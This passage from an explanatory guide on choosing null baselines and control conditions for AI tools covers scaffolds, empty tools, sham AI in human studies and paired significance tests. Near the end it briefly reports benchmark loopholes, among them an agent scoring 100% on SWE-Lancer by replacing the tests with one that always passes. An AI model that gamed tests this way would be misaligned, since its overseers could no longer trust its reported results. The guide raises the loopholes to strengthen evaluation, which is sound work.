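To test whether feedback from one round to the next helps, a null baseline would send the same model the original prompt every time, score each program with the same evaluator and keep the best. It needs the same budget as the evolving system, including the cost of any failed runs. Matching the number of calls would not be enough, because prompts that contain earlier programs are longer and cost more.

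A graph in which the best score keeps rising is weak evidence for evolution, because the best score in a growing collection can never fall. If independent programs had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best score after *n* of them would be n / (n + 1), which is 0.50 after one program, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred, without any learning from one program to the next. Evolution has to beat this curve at equal cost. The comparison matters to someone deciding which method to use next time, but it may not matter to a user who only wants a better scheduling rule, since the rule saves as much money whichever method found it.

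### When the scaffold wins

Scaffolds can greatly raise or lower a model's score. On the Princeton leaderboard, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 56% with one scaffold and 18% with another. The second score was lower than the score for doing nothing, and the second scaffold cost nearly twice as much as the first.

The scaffold clearly helped in the case of AutoMOOSE, which turns a plain-English request into a simulation of how a material's microscopic structure changes, using a physics program called MOOSE. MOOSE input files often exceed a hundred lines, and one mistake can stop the simulation. AutoMOOSE divides the work among six agents, which plan the simulation, write the input, run it, check that it finished, analyse the results and test them against physical laws. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) compares this system with a single model that writes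 the input directly. Over repeated trials, the single model succeeded on 3 to 7 of 8 tasks, while AutoMOOSE succeeded on all 8 every time.

They conclude that the agentic layer, and not the model alone, makes the results reproducible. But the full pipeline can correct a failed simulation up to three times, while raw generation by a single model has no such loop. Suppose the single model solves 5 of 8 tasks, the middle of its range, and its failures are independent. With three further tries and a perfect checker, it would solve each task with probability

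1 − (3/8)⁴ ≈ 98%

That is an average of 7.8 tasks out of 8, with all eight solved in about 85% of trials. Independent failures at this rate could produce a result that varies between 3 and 7. Plain retries might therefore explain much of the advantage, although real failures may be less independent and MOOSE's error messages are an imperfect check.

AutoMOOSE also contains knowledge that the single model has to supply itself. For example, it uses fixed formulas to convert measurable properties of a material into the coefficients that the simulation needs. To measure these effects separately, one could compare the full pipeline with the single model given these formulas, and then with the single model given the formulas and three retries. If AutoMOOSE still did better than the second version, its advantage could be credited to the division of labour.

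The pipeline did worse on a larger set of 25 tasks with stricter criteria. It wrote valid input for all 25, but only 15 results passed every physical test. Manna and colleagues traced the failures to two defects in the part that generates the input. A fixed procedure removes random errors but can repeat the same mistake on many tasks, and retrying does not correct it.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a comparison matched on cost. Their system, Veritas, has a language model write a program that judges whether an agent completed a task, before any attempt at the task exists. Veritas is an existing scaffold, OpenCode, with three additions: a list of the evidence the judging program will see, a library of rules from fields such as finance and law, and some principles for writing such programs. The model was GLM-5.2 in both versions. They scored the programs by how well their verdicts agreed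 with the official ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Benchmark | OpenCode | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.336 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.548 |

On τ²-bench, Veritas used fewer prompt tokens than OpenCode (97.0 million versus 104.5 million), so a bigger budget can't explain the gain. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because repeated runs of another scaffold differed by at most 0.083. However, the team designed the additions while working on the first two benchmarks. The last two, with gains of 0.129 and 0.074, are a better test because the team added them after the design was final.

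The τ²-bench result also combines the effects of structure and information. The rule library includes 77 statements from other airline tasks in the same benchmark, which plain OpenCode did not have. Testing OpenCode with the library but without the other two additions would show how much the information contributed. Veritas does not use the library on the two terminal benchmarks, so the smaller gains there must come from the other additions.

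### Why an empty tool differs from no tool

A tool is often the ingredient in question, and the simplest way to test it is to take it away. But the mere presence of a tool can change what a model does. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 easy questions, each related to a tool that could not answer it. With a tool for looking up the current weather, for instance, the question might be which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the questions with and without the tool:

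| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Overall, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Needless calls to the tool cannot fully explain the drop, because Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling it in only 7.8% of cases. Flash-Lite answered a question about an anemometer correctly without the tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer.

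Adding a short instruction that tools were optional and did not restrict the model's general knowledge raised the average with the tool to 88.0%, which supports this explanation. But with that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on fewer of the questions that needed it (72.4%, down from 94.4%) and answered fewer of them correctly.

Removing a tool therefore makes two changes at once. The model loses the information the tool returns, and it also no longer sees the tool in its prompt. An empty tool, with the same name and description but no useful output, separates the two effects, much as a sham condition does in studies with people:

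tool − no tool = (tool − empty tool) + (empty tool − no tool)

Suppose an agent scores 70% with a search tool, 70% without it and 55% with one that returns nothing. Having the tool lowers the score by 15 points, and the search results raise it by 15. A developer who saw only the first two scores might conclude that searching is useless and drop the tool, when rewording its description could have kept the benefit and removed the harm.

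The developer still needs to test the agent without the tool. If the developer compared only the real tool with the empty one, the 15-point gain would look like a reason to keep the tool, even though the agent does just as well without it. Paturi and colleagues recommend including a matched condition without tools in such evaluations. They did not test empty tools, and their questions never needed the tool, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for an agent that relies on its tools.

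The output of an empty tool can also affect the agent's behavior. An error message may lead the agent to use up its budget on repeated calls, while a blank result may suggest that the answer doesn't exist. Results from a different query can mislead the agent because they look normal, as wrong images did in the tests of vision-language models. A developer can check for these problems by counting the calls and reading some of the logs. If the agent calls the empty tool ten times as often as the real one, the comparison measures how the agent handles a broken tool as well as how much the real tool's information helps.

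## Sham AI assistance in studies with people

A language model can answer differently just because its prompt lists a tool, even one that cannot help, and people also react to the presence of a tool. Someone who expects help from an AI may concentrate harder, spend longer on the task, or judge their own work more kindly. They may also benefit from a clear screen layout that has nothing to do with AI. Comparing people who have an AI tool with people who don't measures all these effects together with the AI's own contribution. A sham condition, in which people believe they have AI help but get none, can separate that contribution from the other effects.

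### What each control group leaves unexplained

Researchers can choose between several control groups, and each allows a different conclusion:

| Control group | What its members get | What could explain a better result with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing new | The AI, expectation, attention, extra time or the interface |
| Waiting list | The AI tool, but only after the study | All of the above, or people putting off changes while they wait |
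| Ordinary software | A similar program without the AI | The AI or expectation |
| Similar activity | For example, the same chatbot on another topic | The content, or different expectations of the two activities |
| Sham | The same screen and description, but no working AI | The AI, if both groups are equally convinced |

*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to review the control groups in trials of health chatbots. Druart and colleagues warn that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as minimal educational material. They think a good control may have to match the chatbot's look and level of interaction, as well as the time and attention people receive.

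A trial that compares AI help, sham help and no help can split the total benefit in two, much as an empty tool does for an AI agent. The difference between the AI and sham groups is what the working AI adds, and the difference between the sham and no-help groups is what belief and the interface add. The no-help group is necessary because people in the sham group also improve through practice or recover on their own. Druart and colleagues call the whole change after a sham the "placebo response", and reserve "placebo effect" for the part due to mechanisms such as expectation.

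### Word puzzles with a pretend AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments that compared sham AI assistance with no assistance, but neither experiment included a working AI.

For the first, they recruited 369 people and analysed data from the 255 who had understood the instructions and made a reasonable attempt. Everyone got the same 20 word puzzles in random order. One group expected no assistance. A second believed that a system would adjust the difficulty to their errors. A third believed that an AI would adjust it to their pulse and facial expressions, supposedly read through the webcam. Nothing actually adjusted the difficulty.

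People with the error-based sham rated their expected performance higher than the unaided group did, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam sham had no significant effect on either rating. The error-based group solved 71% of the puzzles, the webcam group 68% and the unaided group 71%, with no significant differences.

In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam sham and 40 without it, in either order. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. On average, people expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the sham and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2% and 60.8%, or about 24.5 and 24.3 puzzles. Their forecasts were about right for the sham but too low for working alone. By Kosch and colleagues' calculation, the results favour no difference in performance over a difference by 7.7 to 1. After finishing, people still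 thought the sham had helped.

People who expected more from the sham tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues see this as partial support for an effect on performance. But practice could produce the same pattern, since people who used the sham second might expect more and solve more. And if high expectations had helped some people without hurting others, average performance should have risen too.

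### When people expect a bad AI

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations instead. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed the data from 64. A letter flashed on a screen for 50 milliseconds, and participants had to choose which of two letters it was. They did this 400 times, supposedly with an AI active for 200 and inactive for the other 200. Electrodes on their fingers were meant to convince them that the AI was adapting the pace to their stress, but the pace varied at random throughout.

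Before starting, 33 participants read that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. The other 31 read that it had improved performance and reduced stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers with the AI and 130 without it.

Kloft and colleagues also report that people performed slightly better with the sham active, whichever description they had read. People answered in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 without the sham, and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4%. A model of decision-making fitted to the responses suggested that people gathered information faster with the sham active and needed slightly more of it before answering.

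The effect on speed has a standardised size of 0.12, meaning that the average difference was 12% of the standard deviation of the differences between people. Practice had a larger effect, cutting the average time from 619 to 596 milliseconds between the two halves of the experiment. Kloft and colleagues analysed about 22,500 single responses with a model that allowed people to differ in overall speed, but not in how much the sham affected them. Such a model can overstate how certain the result is. A simple test on the averages of the 58 people in this analysis gives

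t = 0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9

A value of about 2 would be significant. For the number of correct answers people expected to get, the standardised difference was 0.53 among 64 people, and the same calculation gives 4.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sham raised people's expectations, but weak evidence that it made them faster.

Belief in the sham did not seem to matter either. Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect on speed was no smaller among the rest. If expectation had caused the effect, it would probably have been weaker in people who doubted the AI. However, Kloft and colleagues asked about belief only after revealing the deception, so some people may have falsely claimed to have seen through it.

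They then repeated the expectation part of the study online, giving 90 people the negative description. Some had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. This group expected about 3 more right answers with the AI, which is not distinguishable from zero, though they still expected to be faster. The others, who could continue without answering correctly, expected about 20 more right answers. So some of the optimism in the laboratory may have come from people who hadn't understood the description.

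### An AI mouse that was an ordinary mouse

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, again found that sham AI raised expectations but did not improve performance. They had 28 students click on targets of different sizes and distances. The students used the same computer mouse throughout, but it was described in three ways: as an ordinary mouse, as a mouse with an AI that predicted and smoothed their movements, and as a mouse with an AI that also read signals from their body.

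The students expected to do much better with AI, giving scores of about 5.6 out of 7 for both shams and 3.6 for the ordinary mouse. But their combined speed and accuracy hardly differed, at 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the shams. Neither the error rate nor the reported workload differed significantly. In interviews, students still described the predictive mouse as smoother and faster, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements.

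Von Felten and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 550 people, so their result doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues report. Together, the experiments suggest that expectations strongly influence what people say about an AI tool but have little or no effect on how well they do short, simple tasks. The risk is therefore greatest in studies that rely on people's own reports, including most trials of well-being chatbots.

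### Chatbots for well-being

Many of these trials use a control group that gets nothing. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a 2025 trial, used a waiting list, so participants knew whether they had a chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), 486 US college students either used the well-being app Flourish for six weeks or went without it. Designs like these can show whether offering a chatbot is better than offering nothing, but not whether the AI's replies made the difference, because people who expect to feel better and set aside time for themselves may report feeling better anyway.

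Journaling is a closer match. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who journaled about the same topics, and found that the chatbot conversations improved momentary well-being. Journaling matches the subject and the reflection, but not the experience of getting a reply or people's expectations of AI.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot gave advice. The control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

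Both kinds of conversation briefly raised well-being. Researchers who compared advice only with a waiting list might have credited that rise to the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 on a combined well-being score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice had improved more than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Without that group, researchers might have credited the greater improvement to the advice as well.

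The two groups probably had different expectations, since people may hope for more from advice on a personal problem than from a chat about hobbies. That would have favoured the advice group, which makes its lack of an advantage more convincing. But the control chatbot also made suggestions, and 59.5% of people in the control group reported following its advice, compared with 75.6% in the advice groups. The control therefore included some of what was being tested, which would make a real benefit harder to detect. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

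### A tutor with and without AI

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared human and AI-drafted tutoring on the same screen without deceiving anyone. The study included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools that used Eedi's mathematics platform. When a pupil in the control group got a question wrong, the platform showed a pre-written hint. Pupils in the tutoring group instead entered a text chat. In some chats, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show when.

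| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Human tutor with LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Compared only with hints, LearnLM would have appeared to improve corrections by 27.6 percentage points. A human tutor alone achieved 25.8 of those points, so nearly all the gain came from having a live tutor of some kind.

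The human tutor alone is a matched null for the claim that LearnLM's drafts improve tutoring, because the same pool of tutors worked in both kinds of chat. On the next unit, the drafts were associated with a gain of 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The tutors also knew when they had drafts, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from them. If they used these methods in chats without drafts, the true difference may be larger. The trial can't show how well LearnLM would teach alone. Tutors sent 76.4% of its drafts with at most a tiny edit, but what they did with the rest might have affected the results.

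### Doctors who know they have AI

In a 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, all the clinicians used the same medical-record program, with its AI assistant switched on for some and off for the control group. Patients and the staff who interviewed them didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, so patients' expectations should have been the same in both groups. The clinicians did know, and an assistant that checks their decisions might make them more careful even if its advice were worthless.

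*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a 2024 trial protocol, has radiologists look for bulges in the brain's blood vessels with help from either a real AI or a sham AI, without knowing which. The protocol warns that radiologists who know they are working with an AI may try to outperform it or rely on it too much, and either would obscure the AI's own effect.

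### Comparing people with their own unaided answers

If people answer a question before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards, the unaided answer can serve as the null. It comes from the same person on the same case, with the same scoring but no advice:

effect of advice = final accuracy − unaided accuracy

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, applied this to public data from five earlier studies. In one, 258 people planned trips of varying complexity with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Liu looked only at the cases with wrong advice, where final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task. Complexity had a clear effect (χ² = 14.02, p < 0.001), but this alone doesn't show that complex tasks leave people more vulnerable to bad advice.

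But people's unaided accuracy on the same cases varied in much the same way. Average accuracy was 47.3% unaided and 45.7% after the wrong advice. When Liu adjusted for unaided accuracy, in effect comparing people who started out equally accurate, the statistic for complexity fell to 4.26 (p = 0.119). Complexity may still have some effect, but most of the apparent vulnerability was there before anyone saw the advice.

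The measure does detect harm from bad advice in other studies. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 points in a study of judgments about art and by 7 points in a study of skin diagnoses. In a chess study, when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%, the share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21%. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable change.

A person who ignores the AI will never lose accuracy to wrong advice, just as an agent that does nothing never makes an unnecessary edit. In the art study, people who were misled less by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting results for both wrong and right advice. The unaided answer is also an imperfect null, because people may not try hard at first if they know advice is coming, and they may be reluctant to change an answer once they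 have committed to it.

### Making a sham convincing

A sham AI controls for expectation only while people believe it is real. To make theirs convincing, von Felten and colleagues staged a small set-up error and asked students to take off their watches, supposedly so that the fake sensor could work. No student suspected a deception, even when asked directly. A sham is easier to hide when the supposed AI works in the background. People would soon notice if a chatbot gave useless replies. A program that marked scans at random might mislead doctors, and the real AI's lead would then include the harm done by the sham.

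One solution is to design a sham that lacks only the part being tested. *Behavioral Modification as a Putative Mediator of Digital Therapeutic Response* describes a trial of an app for jaw disorders in which the sham looked and worked the same but had no exercises, education or other therapeutic content. Both groups kept a diary and received weekly reports and supportive phone calls. The same approach could work for an AI coach, with a sham that gives fixed, general replies instead of personal ones.

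Researchers can also check whether people were fooled. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the sham was a real treatment. In a stricter check, reported in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received diagnostic material from either an AI or a junior colleague and had to guess the source. They were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in 48%. On an index where 0 is perfect blinding and 1 or −1 means everyone could tell, the results were 0.007 for the AI's material and −0.031 for the junior radiologists'.

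### Deception and real benefits

Most shams require researchers to mislead people. Kosch and colleagues explained the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. They acknowledge that a sham may still be unethical for vulnerable patients who need treatment. Researchers can avoid lying by telling participants beforehand that they may get a real or a sham AI, as in drug trials. However, participants who know this may expect less from both.

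A benefit that comes from expectation can still be worth having. Kosch and colleagues suggest that designers could improve people's experience by shaping what they expect. For someone deciding whether to use a well-being chatbot, the comparison with no help may matter most, whatever causes the improvement. But a company that credits the improvement to its AI needs the comparison with a sham. False confidence can also do harm, because a driver who believes that an AI is monitoring the road may pay less attention to the road.

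## How to choose and test a null for a new tool

The seven cases involve very different tools, but in each one researchers had to decide what to remove, what to keep the same and what a tie would mean. AI agents appear twice in the table because researchers tested them against two kinds of null.

| Case | Claim | What the null lacks | What both methods share | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
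| Gene perturbations | A pretrained model can predict a new gene's effect | Any information about which gene it is | Perturbation data, test cases, metric | A low error does not require knowing the gene |
| Thirty-six published methods | A new deep learning design predicts better | That design and any pretraining | Training data and metric, but not always the same test cases | The score does not require that design |
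| Questions about images | The model understands the image | The image | Model, questions, scoring | The text is enough for that score |
| Verbalizers | Activations reveal things that the text does not | The activations | Language model, questions, length limit | The test does not require activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | The autoencoder has learned meaningful features | Full learning in one part | Training text and settings | The score does not require full learning in that part |
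| Agents against doing nothing | The agent can serve customers | Any action | Tasks and grader | The grader rewards inaction |
| Agents against plain retries | Debugging and reflection improve a model's code | The scaffold | Language model and example tests | That accuracy does not require the extra steps |
| AI help for people | The AI improves people's work or well-being | A working AI | Task, screen and expectations | Belief, practice or the screen could explain the benefit |

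None of these comparisons kept everything else the same. Korznikov and colleagues came close, because their partly random autoencoders had the same starting values, order of training data and settings as the fully trained ones. Li and colleagues' comparison was looser because one of the verbalizers had learned to give short answers and the text-only model had not. In studies with people, few researchers try to match participants' expectations between conditions. Kosch and colleagues searched the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and found 27 publications that dealt with placebo effects, only 4 of which compared a working system with a sham.

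### Start from the claim

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that reads a bug report, searches the program's code in several steps and ranks the source files by how likely they are to need fixing. (This example and all its numbers are invented.) The company tests the agent on 400 old bugs and counts a success if the top ten files include one that engineers changed to fix the bug. The agent succeeds on 62% of the bugs.

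If the program has 2,000 files and each fix changed only one, ten random files would include the right one 0.5% of the time. The agent's 62% is far higher, but that comparison doesn't test more specific claims. The company could be claiming that the agent uses the report, that it does better than a keyword search, or that searching in steps improves on the language model alone. Each claim needs a different null because each is about a different ingredient.

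| Null | Score | Agent's lead | What the lead supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten most-often-changed files | 40% | 22 points | The agent is more useful than a fixed list |
| The agent with shuffled reports | 41% | 21 points | The agent uses what the report says |
| Keyword matching | 55% | 7 points | The agent does better than matching words |
| One prompt to the same language model | 60% | 2 points | Searching in steps may help a little |

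The fixed list is a trivial predictor that scores 40% without reading any reports, because bugs cluster in a few busy files. That covers most of the gap between 0.5% and 62%.

In the second row, the agent receives reports about other bugs. Its score falls to about the level of the fixed list, perhaps because it has learned to prefer files that change often. The company could check this by counting how many of the most frequently changed files appear in the agent's lists. Some of the 21 points may also come from the wrong reports misleading the agent, and a run with blank reports would help measure that effect.

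Keyword matching ranks files by the words they share with the report. It accounts for 15 of the 22 percentage points separating the fixed list from the agent, which leaves 7 points for everything else the agent does. Most of those 7 points seem to come from the language model, because a single prompt scores 60%. Only the last 2 points, or 8 bugs out of 400, are evidence that the step-by-step search helps.

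A tool's lead over a null depends on what the null already does well. Adding a step-by-step search to keyword matching might gain 8 points by finding files that describe the problem in different words. The same search might add almost nothing to a language model that already finds those files. A company that reported only the first gain would mislead its customers about how much the search would help them.

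### Nulls that are too weak or too strong

A null of ten random files would be too weak, because anyone with a list of past changes can beat it. A null can also be too strong, if it contains the ingredient it is supposed to lack. Suppose the company claims that its language model, trained on millions of bug reports, understands bugs better than other models do. The single prompt uses the same model, so the 2-point lead is no evidence for or against this claim. A suitable null would be the same agent running on an ordinary language model.

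The text-only null for verbalizers had a similar problem, because it shared the knowledge of the model under study. Li and colleagues invented people to get round this. They also suggest collecting questions that two models answer differently when given the same text. If one model changes its answer after receiving the other's activations, it may be using information from them.

Researchers can catch both errors by writing down, before running anything, which results would support the claim and which would count against it. The null is too weak if any sensible method would beat it, and probably too strong if the tool could easily tie with it even when the claim is true.

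### Should the null have the same information?

At a 2005 MIT talk, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay asked the speaker whether any of the baselines had the same information as the new method. None did, so the results the speaker used to show that the technique was good could just as well have come from the extra information. In the published paper, the baselines had that information too.

Asking the same question about the bug example reveals a flaw. The agent can open the source files, but the single prompt contains only the report and a list of file names. The 2-point lead therefore combines the effect of searching in steps with the effect of seeing the code. A closer null would use keyword matching to choose the most relevant passages of code and add them to the prompt. If the score then rose to 62%, the company would have no evidence that the steps help.

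Researchers should give the tool and the null equal information, except when the information is itself the ingredient, as with images and activations. When exact equality isn't possible, it is safest to give the advantage to the method that the result counts against. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did this with UCE, one of the foundation models in their study of gene perturbations. UCE had no built-in way to simulate a perturbation, so they gave it the true measured values for the perturbed genes, although these came from the test data. UCE still failed to beat the simple nulls, and the advantage makes that result more convincing. If UCE had won, the result would have been hard to interpret.

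### Should the null get the same tuning?

Developers may spend months improving a tool but only an afternoon on the baseline it is compared with. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) report that in software engineering, the published advantage of a complex method has repeatedly shrunk when someone re-tested it against a carefully built simple one. They trace this kind of test to a 1995 book by Cohen, who argued that researchers should always compare sophisticated methods with seemingly stupider ones. Sometimes the simple method needs no tuning. On 20 optimisation tasks, Menzies and colleagues found that simulated annealing, a search method from 1983, matched or beat more elaborate kinds of local search while using its original settings.

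Equal tuning could mean the same settings or the same effort. Korznikov and colleagues used the same settings for their nulls as for the fully trained autoencoders, which makes the comparison easy to describe. But settings that suit a fully trained autoencoder may not suit one with frozen parts, so the nulls might have scored higher with their own settings. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly left the published gene models at their default settings and capped the time for adapting each one at three days. Some models may have needed longer, though a biologist using them would probably start with the defaults too.

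Equal effort is usually the fairer rule. The company could try 20 settings for the agent and 20 for keyword matching, then choose the best of each on a separate set of old bugs. If it chose them by their scores on the 400 test bugs, the winners' scores would be partly luck. With unlimited tuning, a developer who keeps adding features to the keyword search may eventually rebuild the agent.

### Should the null cost the same?

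Suppose the agent calls its language model 30 times per report. The company could send the single prompt 30 times and rank the files by how often the model names them. If this also scored 62%, the agent's steps would be no better than repeating the prompt. As with the coding agents, both methods should use the same amount of computing because the claim is that the steps make good use of extra computing.

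There is no point in making keyword matching use as many resources as the tool, because needing fewer is one reason to prefer it. Menzies and colleagues built a 30-line text filter that picks out relevant research papers after people have labelled some examples. On three of four collections, it found as large a share of the relevant papers as an established tool, FASTREAD, with about a third as many labels. On the fourth, it improved faster at first but levelled off below FASTREAD. A researcher with little time for labelling might still choose the filter there, but one who needs to find every relevant paper would not. A report of such a comparison should include both the resources used and the scores, so that readers can make this choice themselves.

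### Test the test

As a positive control, the company can submit the files that engineers actually changed, which should score 100%. If they score only 93%, perhaps because some files have since moved, no tool could score higher than 93%. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar check for agent benchmarks, using a program that solves every task automatically.

High scores can also reveal errors. Zhu and colleagues checked CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, and found that agents kept passing one kind of attack. The agents were on the same network as the target server and could contact it directly, without attacking anything. Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers blocked this route. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes. The bug-finding agent might also have a shortcut if its copy of the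 code includes the history of later changes, because it could look up the fix. The company should therefore give it the code as it stood when the report arrived.

Another useful check is a comparison that should find no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, alongside known positive controls. The company could likewise run its agent twice on the same 400 reports. If the two runs disagree about 30 of them, some of the agent's disagreements with the single prompt are probably random too.

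### Fix the metric and the margin in advance

The best metric depends on how people will use the tool. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues make this point about gene perturbation models in a 2026 review, and they consider the dispute over those models unresolved. Counting the top ten files makes sense if engineers will look through ten. If they open only the first file, the company should count how often that file is right. A company that tries both metrics and publishes only the more favorable result will exaggerate how well its tool works.

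The company also needs to decide the smallest difference that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls this the smallest effect size of interest. Suppose the agent costs $1.80 more per report than the single prompt, and each extra success saves an engineer an hour, worth $60. The agent covers its extra cost if it succeeds on at least 3 more reports in every 100, because 1.80 / 60 = 3%. A margin of 3 percentage points is therefore reasonable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical reason like this rather than picking a round number, and says the margin must be set before seeing the data.

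### Compare the methods case by case

When two methods attempt the same cases, only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help to decide which is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares a repair tool with the plain model on 20 tasks. The tool gets 8 right that the model got wrong, and 1 wrong that the model got right. The two have the same result on the other 11. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 9 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time.

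This is McNemar's test. With more cases, researchers usually use an approximation:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of cases that only the first method gets right, and *c* is the number that only the second gets right. A value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05, so a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally good.

Suppose the company improves its agent, updates the language model in both methods and collects 400 new reports. The agent now succeeds on 288 (72%) and the single prompt on 272 (68%). The table shows two ways in which this could happen:

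| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 248 | 188 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 100 |
| Only the prompt right | 24 | 84 |
| Both wrong | 88 | 28 |
| χ² | 16² / 64 = 4.0 | 16² / 184 = 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.24 |

The agent leads by 16 reports in both columns. In 64 coin tosses, we would expect 32 heads, give or take about 4, so 40 would be unusual. In 184 tosses, we would expect 92, give or take about 7, so 100 would not be surprising. The lead is therefore fairly convincing in the first column but could easily be luck in the second. A test that ignored the pairing and used only the totals, 288 and 272, would give a p-value of about 0.22 in both columns. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question instead.

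Even the first result only just passes. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more conservative version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives χ² = 15² / 64 = 3.5 and a p-value of 0.06. The exact coin-toss calculation also gives 0.06. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, judge the exact test too conservative and favour a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.046 here. The company should choose the version before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

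The company should also choose its main comparison before testing. Li and colleagues made several comparisons between verbalizers and the text-only null, and corrected for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If the company tested its agent against all four nulls and planned to announce any win, the threshold would be 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125, and a p-value of 0.046 would not be enough. If it named the single prompt as its main comparison beforehand, the threshold for that comparison would stay at 0.05.

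### How many cases to collect

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of cases with a disagreement / number of cases)

This is 5.6 percentage points with 64 disagreements in 400 cases, and 9.5 points with 184. The test can still detect a smaller difference, as it did in the first column above, but it will often miss one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points, the company would need about 785 reports if the methods disagree on 16% of them, and about 2,260 if they disagree on 46%.

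Some differences are too small to be worth trying to confirm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two language models that disagreed on 241 questions of one benchmark, and one model got just one more question right than the other. It would take about 2.4 million questions to show which was better.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten reports about the same crash are not independent, because a method that finds the fault in one will probably find it in the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that account for such groups. For a similar reason, the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* keeps all paraphrases of a question together when it estimates uncertainty.

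### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

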